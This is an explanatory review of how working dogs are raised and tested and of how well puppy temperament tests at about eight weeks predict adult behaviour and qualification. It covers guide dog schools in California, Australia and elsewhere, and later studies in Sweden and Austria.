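# Predicting working-dog success from puppy temperament tests

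## How working dogs are raised, tested and judged

A working dog is one trained for a job, such as leading a blind person through traffic, picking up dropped things for someone in a wheelchair, or searching luggage for explosives. Many of the organisations that supply these dogs breed their own. They spend about two years on each puppy, and a large share turn out not to suit the work. Since the 1940s, some organisations have therefore given their puppies a short temperament test at about eight weeks. Temperament loosely means how a dog tends to react, including how easily it takes fright, how fast it recovers, and how keen it is on people and toys. The test is cheap, but it is much less clear how well a puppy's reactions at eight weeks predict its work at two years.

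### From the litter to the final decision

Guiding Eyes for the Blind, a guide dog school in New York State, scores its dogs repeatedly as they grow up. Hilby, Rendahl and colleagues (2025) describe the whole sequence in *Temporal consistency of behavior trait measurements in guide dogs*. Staff give each puppy several early socialisation sessions, then test it at seven or eight weeks. The school keeps the puppies that fit best, and some of the others go to other assistance-dog organisations. Roughly 20% of dogs leave at this point, for reasons of health and build as well as behaviour.

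The puppy then moves in with a puppy raiser, a volunteer who keeps it at home and takes it out in public. Every few months, a trainer joins them for a walk in town and scores the dog. About 3% of dogs leave the program during this stage. At around 18 months, the dog returns to the school, spends a couple of nights in a kennel, and takes a second staged test with a handler it does not know. About another 7% leave at this stage.

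Formal training follows. About three months in, the instructor puts on a blindfold and lets the dog guide. About three months later, the dog must pass a harder version of this test to qualify, after which it can start working with a blind client. Dropping a dog from the program at any stage is called a release.

Other schools follow the same stages on different timetables. According to Guide Dogs UK's *Guide dog facts*, its dogs move to a raiser at eight weeks, start formal training at about 14 months, and are matched with an owner at about two years. Canine Companions, an American assistance-dog organisation, leaves its dogs with raisers for 18 months and then trains them for six months.

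Schools use the puppy test for different purposes. Guide Dogs UK aimed to remove only 3% of its puppies based on the test, according to *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* (Harvey and colleagues, 2017). At Guiding Eyes, 20% leave at the puppy-test stage. CNIB Guide Dogs in Canada tests puppies at seven weeks to match them with suitable homes, according to its *Puppy Raising and Program Journey Communication Timelines* for volunteers. A forecast that is good enough for matching puppies with homes may be far too weak for deciding which ones to remove.

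Police and military programmes move faster. The US Defense Department breeds Belgian Malinois, a shepherd breed, at Lackland in Texas. Sanchez (2012), in *Breeding Program Turns Puppies Into Troops*, describes puppies that go to foster homes at eight weeks and return at seven months. For the next five months, trainers take them around aircraft, vehicles, strange buildings and gunfire. At about 12 months, the programme evaluates them for a roughly 120-day course in patrol work and drug and bomb detection. The 37th Training Wing's *Military Working Dog Breeding and Foster Program* page warns prospective fosterers that an eight-week-old puppy is not guaranteed to become a working dog. In 2012 the programme aimed to supply only about a third of the military's dogs, and the United States still relies on foreign suppliers for explosives-detection dogs, so a buyer may never see the dog as a puppy.

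The jobs also call for different temperaments, so the same puppy score can be a good sign for one job and a bad sign for another. *Selecting Dogs for Explosives Detection* (Lazarowski, Waggoner and colleagues, 2020) describes a good explosives dog as one that likes searching by scent for its own sake, wants a toy enough to work through hundreds of repetitions for it, and stays steady in a crowded station. That desire for toys would be a problem in a guide dog if it left its work to chase a ball. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* (Bray and colleagues, 2021) cites research linking heightened anxiety to success in drug-detection dogs, the reverse of the pattern in guide dogs.

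### Why anyone wants an early answer

Schools would like to remove unsuitable dogs before formal training starts, because that is the most expensive phase. Guide Dogs UK puts the cost of breeding, raising and training one guide dog at £77,000, with another £25,000 to support the partnership afterwards. For North American assistance dogs, Hilby and McCue (2026), in *Decoding the path to success*, put the cost of training at $30,000 to $50,000. In their example, an organisation raises 100 dogs a year at $45,000 each, and ten more successes would save it $450,000 a year in spending on dogs that never work.

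Training places are also scarce, so each one given to a dog that will fail lengthens the waiting list for dogs. The Seeing Eye's *Our Mission* (2026), a fact sheet from the New Jersey guide dog school, lists about 500 puppies born each year, 35 full-time instructors, and up to 230 people matched with a dog. Canine Companions placed 603 dogs in 2025, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) names a shorter wait as the organisation's single goal. *Chesterfield group needs volunteer puppy raisers to help shorten wait* (Fultz, 2026) reports a two-year waiting list.

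Releasing an unsuitable dog early also benefits the dog, because it goes to a better home sooner. Unsuitable dogs often stay in a programme until they are one or two years old, and Solomon, Shamis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* that training can be stressful and frustrating for a dog that does not fit the role.

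The failure rate depends a good deal on which dogs one counts. The Seeing Eye reports that about 60% of the dogs that return for formal training succeed, counting those it keeps for breeding as successes. Solomon and colleagues also started from the return for training and counted breeding dogs as successes, yet only 314 of 990 dogs (32%) succeeded at the Israel Guide Dog Center. They counted dogs that went into other service work as failures.

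For assistance dogs more broadly, Hilby and McCue counted 678 successes and 1,082 releases at six organisations in the United States and Canada, a success rate of 39% (the paper's text gives 47.5%, which does not match its counts). Rates at individual organisations ranged from 36% to 71%. Behaviour accounted for 812 of the releases and health for 270, most often because of skin allergies. Without the health releases, the success rate rises to 46%. A temperament test can't be expected to predict allergies, so a fair trial of one has to count health and behaviour releases separately.

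Fewer figures are available for police and detection dogs. *An exploratory study of associations between judgement bias, demographic and behavioural characteristics* (2025) reports on 39 trainee medical detection dogs, which learn to smell disease. Trainers had rejected 16 of them (41%) by the end of the study, but the other 23 were still in the programme, so the final failure rate may be higher. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability and Validity of Behavioural Tests* (Brady, Cracknell and colleagues, 2018) cites an average of about 50% of dogs becoming fully operational across all sectors, including police and military work.

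### Fifteen minutes at eight weeks

A puppy test is a short series of staged situations for a puppy up to about three months old. *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs* (Riemer and colleagues, 2014) lists meeting unfamiliar people, playing and exploring among the usual parts. The test at Guiding Eyes takes 12 to 15 minutes.

Typically, a person the puppy has never met brings it into a controlled space. The tester calls the puppy, strokes it and handles it briefly, then rolls a ball past to see whether the puppy chases it and brings it back. They may also play tug. The puppy is then exposed to a sudden noise or an odd object, or has to cross an obstacle. Almost any puppy will startle at a loud enough noise, so testers often care less about the startle than about whether the puppy recovers and investigates, and how soon.

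Testers can record whether a puppy shows specific behaviours, such as trembling or biting, time its behaviour with a stopwatch, or rate it on a scale. Guiding Eyes uses the Behavior Checklist, on which trained staff score 52 behaviours. Assistance-dog organisations around the world have also adopted it. Nearly all the items run from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable), with a written description for each score. The school's puppy scores also draw on what staff saw in earlier socialisation sessions, so they are based on somewhat more than a quarter of an hour of observation.

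The scores on related items then have to be combined, and the method matters. A puppy that scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 on four related items averages 4, but it also had one severe reaction, which might be what ends its career. Hilby and colleagues ran their analysis twice, once with the average of each group of items and once with the lowest score in each group.

### Does the trait last, and does the dog qualify?

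Studies of puppy tests often conflate whether a bold puppy grows into a bold dog with whether it becomes a guide dog, but the two questions can have different answers.

To find out whether a dog's scores stay consistent over time, researchers score the same dogs twice and compare. Riemer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that found an average correlation between early and later scores of 0.30 for dogs under a year old and 0.51 for older dogs, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Young dogs' scores were therefore less consistent than older dogs', but their early scores were still related to their later ones.

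To find out whether a puppy's temperament predicts success at work, researchers need to know what became of the dog. A trait may last for life and make no difference to the job. Even when a trait matters, a dog that has it may be released because of itchy skin, or because its organisation releases two dogs in three. The term "predictive validity", meaning how well a score forecasts a later outcome, is used both in studies of whether traits last and in studies of whether they predict success at work, so readers need to know which outcome a study measured. Hilby and colleagues, for example, followed 3,969 Labradors and tested how well earlier checklist scores predicted later checklist scores, but not whether they predicted qualification.

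### One hundred invented puppies

Suppose a school tests 100 puppies and predicts that every puppy scoring below a cut-off will fail. It then trains all 100 to check the prediction. This example ignores dogs released for health reasons.

| | Qualified | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to succeed | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Predicted to fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all the dogs that qualify, whatever their score: 70%. Positive predictive value is the share of the predicted successes that do succeed, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Negative predictive value is the share of the predicted failures that do fail, 10 of 20, or 50%. The share of failures caught is 10 of 30, or 33%. (Some papers treat failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two predictive values.)

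The test correctly predicted 60 successes and 10 failures among 100 puppies, which made it 70% accurate. Predicting success for every puppy would have been equally accurate, because 70 of them qualified, but it would have identified none of the failures. The 70% accuracy is therefore no evidence that the test works.

The other measures are meaningful only when compared with chance. If the school had picked its 20 predicted failures at random, about 6 of them would have failed, because 30% of all the puppies do. The test's negative predictive value is 50%, compared with 30% by chance. Its positive predictive value is 75%, compared with 70%, and it catches 33% of failures, compared with 20%. The invented test is therefore somewhat informative, but it may not be informative enough, since a school that acted on it would turn away ten future guide dogs to avoid ten failures. That might still be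 worthwhile if puppies are cheap and training places are expensive. To fill 100 places with puppies that pass the test, the school would have to breed 125, and it would get 75 qualified dogs instead of 70.

Predictive values also change with the base rate, even when the test stays the same. An organisation might qualify only 40 dogs in 100, about the rate that Boston University's *The Path of an Aspiring Assistance Dog* gave for Canine Companions in 2017. If this test still passed six in every seven good dogs there and caught a third of the bad ones, about 74 of every 100 puppies would pass, but only 34 of those would qualify. The positive predictive value would drop from 75% to 46%, so comparing that figure across two schools is close to meaningless without their base rates.

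In the Guiding Eyes data, a high positive predictive value can mostly reflect how many dogs score well later, whatever their early score. For a group of items the researchers call resilience, using average scores, the positive predictive value was 98% and the negative predictive value was 3%, averaged over all the pairs of evaluations they compared. Hilby and colleagues take positive predictive values like this to mean that a good early score is highly predictive of a good later one. But about 97% of dogs with a poor early score also scored well later, compared with about 98% of dogs with a good one. The difference was larger when the lowest score was used instead of the average, with 86% of dogs with a good early score and 75% of those with a poor one scoring well later.

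Some of this comes from how the school works. Trainers put effort into the weak dogs and release the worst, and a released dog has no later scores to confirm the early warning. Any programme that acts on its own test will have this problem.

Inter-rater reliability is how far two people who score the same dog agree. If they disagree, the score depends partly on who gave it. Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of a Behavior Test for Predicting Puppies' Suitability as Detection Dogs*, found high agreement between their observers, and Riser, Russenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers*, describe a certification test of agreement for people who score the Behavior Checklist. A prediction rule also needs to be checked on held-out data, meaning dogs that played no part in building it. A rule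 fits the quirks of the dogs used to build it, so its accuracy on those dogs overstates its accuracy on new ones.

### How often researchers had checked

As of 2018, studies of behavioural tests for working dogs seldom reported whether the tests gave consistent results. Brady and colleagues searched three databases for studies that used behavioural tests, excluding questionnaires, on working dogs or candidates of any age. They selected 16 papers from 13,691 records. Four of the 16 reported whether different observers agreed, three reported whether a single observer scored consistently within a session, and four reported whether dogs scored similarly when tested again. The reviewers asked the corresponding authors for the missing statistics, but one declined, one had nothing to add, and the rest did not reply or had email addresses that no longer worked.

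Without a reliability figure, a failed prediction is hard to interpret. If a puppy's score does not predict the adult dog's behavior, the dog may have changed, or two testers might never have agreed on the score. These gaps were probably more common than the review found, because it covered only peer-reviewed papers in English, which Brady and colleagues expected to describe the better-documented tests.

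More of the papers looked at whether test scores predicted success, and the results were mixed. Willingness to work predicted success in several studies of guide, police and detection dogs, and friendliness towards people did so in some studies of guide and police dogs. Keenness on toys predicted success for police and detection dogs but mostly not for guide dogs. The findings conflicted on fear, which the tests measured more than any other trait. The review also contradicts itself on this point. In its results section, recovery from a noise predicted guide dog success in one study of older dogs, while puppies' reactions to noise did not predict it in another. Its discussion reverses these findings. The difference in sample size adds to the difficulty, with 43 dogs in the first study and 587 in the second. Brady and colleagues suspect that many organisations concentrate on fearfulness anyway,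 partly because they mistakenly believe that a confident dog is just a dog without fear.

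## The first puppy tests, at guide dog schools in California and Australia

Guide Dogs for the Blind, in San Rafael, California, had a much higher failure rate in its early years than most schools have now. It opened in 1942 and looked for dogs in the best kennels of Europe and the United States. Even after careful screening, it could seldom train more than two in ten of these adult dogs, according to an admiring Sports Illustrated article, *A New Lead to Superdogs* (1960). Clarence Pfaffenberger, the school's volunteer director of research, wanted a test that would pick out promising dogs as puppies. He asked around at kennel club meetings and dog shows and found that none existed. In the late 1940s he took the problem to John Paul Scott, a psychologist at Bar Harbor, Maine, who was studying dogs in the hope of learning about people.

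Scott believed that puppies go through critical periods, stretches of a few weeks when experience has an unusually lasting effect. Pfaffenberger built his test around one of these periods, from seven to twelve weeks of age, when a puppy can already learn simple commands and starts to form its permanent attitude to people.

### A month of testing

Until a puppy was seven weeks old, it met only a few kennel workers. From eight weeks, it spent half an hour a week with a handler, who walked it on a leash, showed it how to sit, heel and come, and rolled a rubber ball for it to fetch. Pfaffenberger considered fetching especially important because he thought it showed a puppy's willingness to please. The puppy then encountered new people, noises and animals, such as cats. Two observers scored it from zero to five on how fast it learned, how playful or shy it was, and how well it handled each new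 situation.

At the end of the twelfth week, eight experts watched each puppy walk along a mock city block with curbs and a fire hydrant, past strolling people and a tricycle left in its way. Then someone pushed a hand cart straight at the puppy. The cart passed the puppy and stopped, and the handler led the puppy back to it. Puppies that got out of the way quickly without showing fear received the best marks. The experts then decided whether the school would keep the puppy.

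The weekly sessions allowed far more observation than a quarter of an hour at eight weeks. They also gave kennel-raised puppies their first extensive contact with people, at an age when Scott thought such contact mattered a great deal, so they might have produced better guide dogs even if the scores had no predictive value.

### From 20% to 90%

Sports Illustrated reported that after two years of comparing scores with later training results, Pfaffenberger could predict with "reasonable accuracy" which 12-week-old puppies had potential. *Early prediction of adult police dog efficiency* (Slabbert and Odendaal, 1999) cites his 1963 book for a "high correlation" between early performance and becoming a guide dog. Neither source gives figures.

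The magazine reported that 90% of the puppies bred at the school were becoming guide dogs by 1960, up from between 20% and 25% originally.

A puppy test alone could hardly have done this. Suppose that 20 of every 100 puppies were good ones that would have qualified without any selection. For a 90% success rate, the test could pass only one bad puppy for every nine good ones. Even if it passed all 20 good puppies, it could pass at most two of the 80 bad ones. The invented test in the previous section, which passed six in seven good dogs and rejected a third of the bad ones, would have raised the success rate from 20% to only about 24%.

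The meaning of the 90% also depends on which puppies it covers. If it covers all the puppies born at the school, the test can't have raised it directly, because a test only removes puppies and doesn't improve them. If it covers only the puppies that passed, the test may have helped, but the figure leaves out the puppies the school had already dropped. The original 20% describes adult dogs that had grown up elsewhere.

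In the same years, the school also changed how it bred and raised its puppies. So many puppies failed the test or barely passed that Pfaffenberger and Scott decided the dogs were at fault, and the school began breeding from the highest scorers and their relatives. One German shepherd, Frankie of Ledge Acres, eventually accounted for half the ancestry of most of its shepherd litters. The school concluded that a puppy had to be living with a family by 12 or 13 weeks. Pfaffenberger thought that staying in the kennel any longer could ruin even a puppy with excellent scores. Scott told the magazine that any dog would behave satisfactorily if people socialised it properly between 3 and 16 weeks. If he was right, a puppy's upbringing may have mattered more than its score.

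The California figures can't separate the effects of the test, the new breeding and the new homes, because Sports Illustrated describes no group of puppies that got the breeding and the homes without the test. Records from Australia give a rough idea of what breeding and home rearing can do. The Royal Guide Dogs for the Blind Association of Australia took in some dogs as adults and others as puppies, and bred the rest itself. *Genetics of traits which determine the suitability of dogs as guide-dogs* (Goddard and Beilharz, 1983) compares how many dogs from each group qualified, among those that reached the trainers between 1965 and 1976. Its account of how the association chose its dogs mentions no puppy test.

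| Origin of the dog | Bred by the association | Raised by a supervised volunteer | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated as an adult | No | No | 19% |
| Donated as a puppy | No | Yes | 33% |
| Bred by the association | Yes | Yes | 47% |

Dogs raised by volunteers did better than dogs donated as adults, and dogs that the association had also bred did better still. Goddard and Beilharz think the first gap probably came from rearing and the second probably from genes. The comparison is imperfect because the association turned away many adult dogs without counting them, and the trainers sometimes knew where a dog had come from. The success rate more than doubled without a puppy test, but it stayed far below 90%, so the California test may have contributed something, or the two schools may have had different standards.

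There is some evidence that standards, or similar factors, shift from year to year. *Genetic and Environmental Factors Affecting the Suitability of Dogs as Guide Dogs* (Goddard and Beilharz, 1982) reports that the success rate among the association's own puppies was 50% for those born in 1968, 19% for 1972 and 40% for 1973 to 1975. The rates for donated puppies were 29%, 9% and 24% over the same years. (These rates count from the day a puppy went to its raiser, and they count breeding dogs as successes.) Some of the groups were small, but both kinds of dog had good and bad years together, so the cause was probably not the dogs. The researchers suggest changes in the puppy-raising scheme, in the training staff, or in how badly the association needed dogs, none of which a puppy's score can predict.

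### Scott and Bielfelt's analysis

In 1976 Scott and S. W. Bielfelt published an analysis of the California puppy tests as a chapter in a book on guide dogs. All the chapter's figures cited here come from later researchers' summaries.

The chapter compared the school's own dogs with dogs donated as adults. According to Goddard and Beilharz, the gap between the two groups widened from 1950 on, which could reflect better breeding or better puppy rearing. The two groups' success rates also rose and fell together from year to year, as they did in Australia.

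The puppy scores were only weakly related to later behaviour. In *Personality Consistency in Dogs*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues (2013) report an average correlation of 0.14 for Scott and Bielfelt's data on 239 dogs. The dogs were first tested at about nine to 12 weeks and assessed again roughly nine months later. At that level of correlation, a puppy that scored well above average would usually grow into a dog only slightly above average. The average given earlier for dogs under a year old was 0.30. Both correlations measure how consistently dogs behaved over time, not whether they qualified as working dogs.

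The summaries conflict on qualification. Gutiérrez Rufo's *Behavioral testing in puppies as working dogs* lists Scott and Bielfelt twice in one table, once as evidence that puppy tests predict adult behaviour and once as evidence that they don't. The entries may concern different questions. The favourable one is about whether tests at eight to 12 weeks predicted a dog's usefulness as a guide, and the review calls them "acceptably predictive". The review also repeats a claim that willingness to fetch, Pfaffenberger's favourite item, had high predictive value. The unfavourable entry is about breeding. The school bred from dogs with high puppy scores, and puppy scores rose over the generations, but the adult qualification rate did not rise to match.

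The breeding result is the more damaging of the two. If the scores are partly inherited, breeding from high scorers should produce puppies with higher scores. It will produce many more guide dogs only if the same inherited traits also matter in adults, and a correlation of 0.14 gives little reason to expect that. A more charitable reading is that the school already qualified most of its dogs, so it had little room to improve.

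The puppy test may also have partly measured temporary effects of the litter a puppy grew up in. Goddard and Beilharz report that 14% of the variation in Scott and Bielfelt's puppy scores was between different litters of the same parents. Such litters draw on the same genes, so these differences probably came from conditions that littermates shared. They found almost no such variation in the Australian records, which describe dogs long after their litters had split up. They suggest that the litter's effect fades once the puppies go to separate homes.

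The school's measurements of its adult dogs were also flawed. According to Goddard and Beilharz, fear, distraction and aggression were the main reasons for releasing dogs in California, but the trainers there did not score those behaviours, and the scores they did give were poorly related to which dogs they released. Even an accurate puppy test would have looked inaccurate when judged by those scores.

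### Fearfulness in Australia

Michael Goddard and Rolf Beilharz began with the reasons dogs were released. In the original records of 1,031 dogs born between 1963 and 1975, fearfulness was the most common reason. It led to the release of 27% of the association's own dogs and 44% of those donated as puppies. Goddard and Beilharz estimated that genes accounted for 46% of the differences between dogs in release for fear (a heritability of 0.46), so a breeder who could measure fear accurately could expect to reduce it.

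In their 1983 paper, Goddard and Beilharz found that success was hard to predict even from grown dogs. When dogs arrived for training at 12 to 18 months, trainers spent about three weeks with each one and scored it on 17 scales, including nervousness, distraction by other dogs, and willingness. A formula built from these scores explained 21% of the variation in which dogs qualified. But the trainers gave the scores while deciding which dogs to accept, so the scores partly reflected that decision. Among the accepted dogs, the best formula explained under 4% of the variation in which ones got through training. Prediction was harder in this group because the trainers had already removed the worst dogs. Goddard and Beilharz do not report checking either formula on held-out data.

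Some of the scores also depended heavily on who gave them. When six trainers watched the same nine dogs, their agreement was 0.70 for nervousness and zero for willingness, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each dog took only one short walk, which gave the trainers little chance to judge a trait like willingness. The researchers also noted that trainers agreed more about well-defined reactions than about vague ones.

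Fear scores partly predicted how dogs behaved when frightened. Among 87 fully trained dogs, those with higher fear scores on arrival tended to work less well in dense crowds and strange places. The arrival scores did not predict specific skills, such as leaving enough room for the handler's right shoulder when passing people.

For younger dogs, the researchers needed a better measure of fear than a trainer's impression. *A factor analysis of fearfulness in potential guide dogs* (Goddard and Beilharz, 1984) recorded whether each dog approached or avoided a large number of things, how it made contact with them, and how it held its tail and body. These measures tended to correlate, which suggests that a dog afraid of one thing is likely to be afraid of others. Goddard and Beilharz then crossed Labradors, German shepherds, boxers and kelpies and took 38 measures of fear (*A multivariate analysis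 of the genetics of fearfulness in potential guide dogs*, 1985). Litters differed in general fearfulness for genetic reasons, with no sign of any other litter effect.

### How early fear can be predicted

In the last paper in the series, *Early prediction of adult behaviour in potential guide dogs*, Goddard and Beilharz (1986) examined how early adult behaviour could be predicted. They tested dogs repeatedly between four weeks and six months of age, then compared the results with the same dogs' fearfulness, activity and learning ability as adults.

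Consistent differences in fearfulness appeared at about eight weeks, and predictions of adult fearfulness improved as the dogs got older. The most useful tests exposed the puppy to a strange person, a strange dog, a strange place or certain unusual objects. Some puppies were consistently more active than others from four weeks, but active puppies did not reliably become active adults. Frightened puppies tended to stop moving, so a tester could mistake a scared puppy for a calm one. None of the tests predicted how well the adult dogs did on learning tasks.

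In *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs*, Riemer and colleagues later described the tests at four to 10 weeks as having low predictive value. Fearfulness was the only trait the Australian tests could predict to some degree by three months, either from a test at that age or from a combined score for tests between eight weeks and three months. Fratkin and colleagues calculated an average correlation of 0.38 for the 1984 data, in which dogs took their first test at 12 to 24 weeks, and 0.20 for the 1986 data. This fits the claim that later tests predict better, but the 1986 work also covered activity and learning, which may have lowered its average.

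Across all 31 studies in the same meta-analysis, fearfulness was among the least consistent traits in dogs first tested before they were a year old, although it was the one trait that Goddard and Beilharz could predict early. Dogs' scores were also more consistent when less time passed between the two tests. A dog tested at six months is closer to adulthood than one tested at eight weeks, so later tests may predict better partly because the wait is shorter, and not only because the puppy has settled into its adult temperament. A school would benefit from testing later in either case.

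Goddard and Beilharz were mainly interested in choosing parents for the next generation. According to Riemer and colleagues, they recommended waiting until dogs were six months old before selecting them for low fearfulness, and the 1986 paper adds that selection would be even more accurate in adults. Waiting adds little work for a breeding programme, which has to raise its future parents anyway. It is less useful to a school deciding which puppies to raise, because by six months a puppy has already spent months with its raiser. A test at that age could still spare a school some formal training, which in Australia began at 12 to 18 months.

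## Traits followed from puppy to adult in Sweden and Austria

Goddard and Beilharz could predict a dog's adult fearfulness to some degree by the time it was three months old. Most schools test puppies earlier and score much more than fear. Researchers in Sweden and Austria have since scored puppies on a range of traits at six to nine weeks and compared the scores with the same dogs' behaviour as adults. They found very little connection, and there are several competing explanations.

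### 630 German shepherds

The largest comparison comes from the Swedish Dog Training Centre. In *Behaviour test for eight-week old puppies* (1998), Erik Wilsson and Per-Erik Sundgren compared the puppy scores of 630 German shepherds with their results on an adult test at 15 to 20 months. The adult test put each dog through seven staged situations, and a tester scored ten characteristics from its reactions.

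The puppy test predicted neither how the adult dogs behaved nor how well they did as service dogs. The Institute of Canine Biology, which runs genetics courses for dog breeders, quotes the paper's conclusion that the match between puppy results and adult performance was "negligible". With 630 dogs, even a correlation of about 0.08 would be statistically significant, so Wilsson and Sundgren are unlikely to have missed a useful one.

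The adult test doesn't seem to have been the problem. According to *Är det möjligt att förutse den vuxna hundens personlighet redan som valp?* (Bergevi, 2020), a Swedish thesis on whether an adult dog's personality can be predicted in puppyhood, Wilsson and Sundgren had already shown that tests of adult dogs could distinguish dogs suited to different kinds of service. They thought eight weeks was too early to test because the puppies still had so much maturing to do.

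Some of the traits were modestly heritable, so the puppy scores were not random either. As in California, though, the genes that affect a puppy's score may matter little once the dog is grown.

### Two smaller Swedish comparisons

Björn Forkman of the University of Copenhagen and three colleagues from the Scandinavian Working Dog Institute later tried a different eight-week test. According to their slides, *An evaluation of an 8-week puppy test*, they put 740 puppies through 11 situations, including a stranger, a small ball, a tug of war, a sound and an obstacle. They compared puppy and adult behaviour for only 197 dogs, from 42 litters and 14 breeds. As adults, these dogs took the Dog Mentality Assessment, a standard Swedish test at about 18 months that scores curiosity, sociability, playfulness, aggression and keenness to chase.

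Forkman and his colleagues found one link of the kind they were looking for. Puppies that chased and bit the small ball tended to be keener chasers as adults. Four other links fell just short of statistical significance. A puppy's calmness during the test and its activity outside the test were both significantly related to aggression in the adult, but these links made little sense.

The presenters called this work in progress and asked whether the audience should take it with a pinch of salt "or a mountain of it". There are good reasons to be very cautious. They had eight puppy measures and five adult traits, and if they compared every pair, about two of the 40 comparisons would look significant by chance. Mixing breeds could also produce a false link. If one breed chases more than another at every age, puppy chasing will be related to adult chasing even if it doesn't predict which puppy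 in a litter will become the keenest chaser.

Bergevi, whose thesis Forkman co-supervised, avoided the breed problem by using only rottweilers. The 162 dogs had taken a similar 11-part puppy test at seven to nine weeks and the Dog Mentality Assessment after turning one. Playful puppies were barely more playful than the others as adults (a correlation of 0.09), and socially confident puppies were no more sociable (−0.08). Four of the 15 correlations were significant, but all were weak, and some seemed to contradict each other. For example, puppies that scored high on "social insecurity" tended to become more sociable and more fearless adults.

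The label "insecurity" may partly explain that result. Bergevi's insecurity score combined items that happened to vary together, and puppies gained points for being curious about the tester and for greeting the tester when picked up, so it is less surprising that high-scoring puppies grew into friendly dogs. Puppies also gained points for not chasing a ball the first time it rolled away. Those with high insecurity scores chased less as adults, which might be a weak version of Forkman's one sensible result.

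### Border collies in Vienna

Stefanie Riemer and her colleagues at the Clever Dog Lab in Vienna started with much younger puppies. For *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs*, they tested 99 border collies at two to 10 days old and 134 at 40 to 50 days, including 93 from the first group. All the dogs went to pet homes. Fifty came back for an adult test at 18 months to two years, and 45 of those had been tested at 40 to 50 days.

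Some trainers test newborn puppies when choosing working dogs, and Riemer used a protocol from one of them, Erik Kersting in Germany. She placed each puppy alone on a blanket marked with squares and recorded how much it moved and cried over two minutes. She then put a finger in its mouth and rated how hard it sucked, from 0 to 12, with 12 for a puppy that could hold up its own weight by sucking.

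Trainers believe that a strong suck is a sign of motivation and predicts a playful dog. The researchers found no support for this, and nothing else in the newborn test predicted later behaviour once they corrected for the number of comparisons. Some of the scores partly reflected body weight, since heavier puppies tended to cry more and suck less strongly. Scores also varied with how long a puppy had been away from its mother.

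The test at six to seven weeks is more relevant to working dogs because it came from a routine used to select service dogs. It took about 20 minutes. The puppy explored a strange room, and then Riemer called it over, stroked it and threw a soft toy for it three times. She held it on its back, gave it a mock veterinary examination and stared into its eyes. Finally, the puppy met a battery-powered toy that looked like a paper bag and moved erratically.

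The adult dogs also explored an unfamiliar room, met a stranger, fetched a ball for their owner and encountered a rolling, laughing toy dog. An experimenter walked slowly towards them, staring at them.

Only exploration was consistent from puppyhood to adulthood. Puppies that moved around and sniffed more in the strange room tended to do the same as adults, and the paper's statistics imply a correlation of about 0.39. The corresponding correlations are about 0.10 for boldness towards the moving toy, almost exactly zero for greeting people, and −0.14 for play, so the most playful puppies were, if anything, slightly less playful as adults. How a puppy reacted to being held did not predict how it reacted to the threatening stranger.

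Even the exploration result is a little uncertain. The researchers report that it remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, with a p-value of 0.008 (chance alone would produce a link this strong about eight times in a thousand). But they made ten comparisons between the puppy and adult tests, and correcting for all ten would have required a p-value of 0.005 or lower.

The other results don't prove that the remaining traits are unrelated, because 45 dogs is a small sample. If the true correlation for a trait were 0.30, a study of that size would detect it only about half the time, even before any correction. Riemer and colleagues accept that a larger sample might have revealed more links but argue that such weak links would help little in judging an individual dog. A correlation of 0.30 leaves 91% of the variation between adult dogs unexplained.

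### Littermates

Every trait in the border collies' puppy test differed between litters. These differences could come from shared genes, a shared mother or a shared home. Some could come from the testing, because Riemer tested each litter at its breeder's house, and a puppy may explore a quiet spare room differently from a cluttered one.

Adult littermates seemed to greet strangers alike and react alike to the threatening approach, but neither effect remained significant after correction. Again, the small sample may be the reason. Riemer and colleagues cite two larger studies, of 503 and 5,959 dogs, that did find effects of litter or early environment on adult behaviour. A litter's influence therefore probably shrinks as the dogs grow up but doesn't disappear, which fits what Goddard and Beilharz suspected about the California puppies. Similarly, in one study of adopted children, the IQs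 of unrelated siblings in the same family had a correlation of 0.26 at age eight and almost none ten years later.

When someone is choosing between puppies from different litters, the difference between them may therefore come partly from the homes they were born in, and that part may fade.

### What the average of 0.30 covers

The meta-analysis by Fratkin and colleagues looks more encouraging at first because it found an average correlation of 0.30 for dogs under a year old. Some later papers give 0.34, but in the original that number applies only to young dogs retested after 10 to 24 weeks.

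Neither number applies specifically to puppy tests at eight weeks. Fratkin and colleagues counted every dog under a year old as a puppy, so their average includes dogs first tested at six months or later. Only three of the 31 studies first tested all their dogs at eight weeks or younger. The average correlation was 0.16 in a study of 76 puppies retested within ten weeks, 0.53 in one of 17 dogs, and 0.83 in one of 144 dogs retested about ten months later. The meta-analysis also leaves out Wilsson and Sundgren's 630 German shepherds, which would presumably have lowered the average.

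The average also hides large differences between traits.

| Trait | First tested before one year | First tested after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Submissiveness | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| Sociability | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Activity | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Fearfulness | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Responsiveness to training | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Only two studies measured aggression in young dogs, and only one measured submissiveness in adults, so those figures are uncertain. The sociability results for young dogs varied so much that the true average could be zero. Still, fearfulness and responsiveness to training, which matter a great deal to a guide dog school, were the two least consistent traits in young dogs. In adults, both were about as consistent as the other traits.

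### Why so little carries over

One explanation is that a seven-week-old puppy is still in the middle of its sensitive period for socialisation, the kind of critical period that Scott described. On one common estimate, this period runs from four to twelve weeks, so Riemer's puppies had most of it ahead of them and would spend part of it in new homes. (Another researcher thinks it ends at about eight weeks.) Goddard and Beilharz's data fit this explanation. None of their tests of fear of objects at six or seven weeks predicted adult fearfulness, but one of three did at eight weeks and two of four did at ten weeks.

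A second explanation, that puppies become more fearful soon after the usual testing age, fits those data equally well. Most puppies are open to nearly everything at six or seven weeks, but their fear responses increase at about nine or ten weeks. A tester who comes before then will see many bold puppies and can't tell which will become nervous. Waiting a few weeks might help, but the test could then be more likely to frighten a puppy and harm its socialisation. Riemer and colleagues point out that this risk is small at six or seven weeks.

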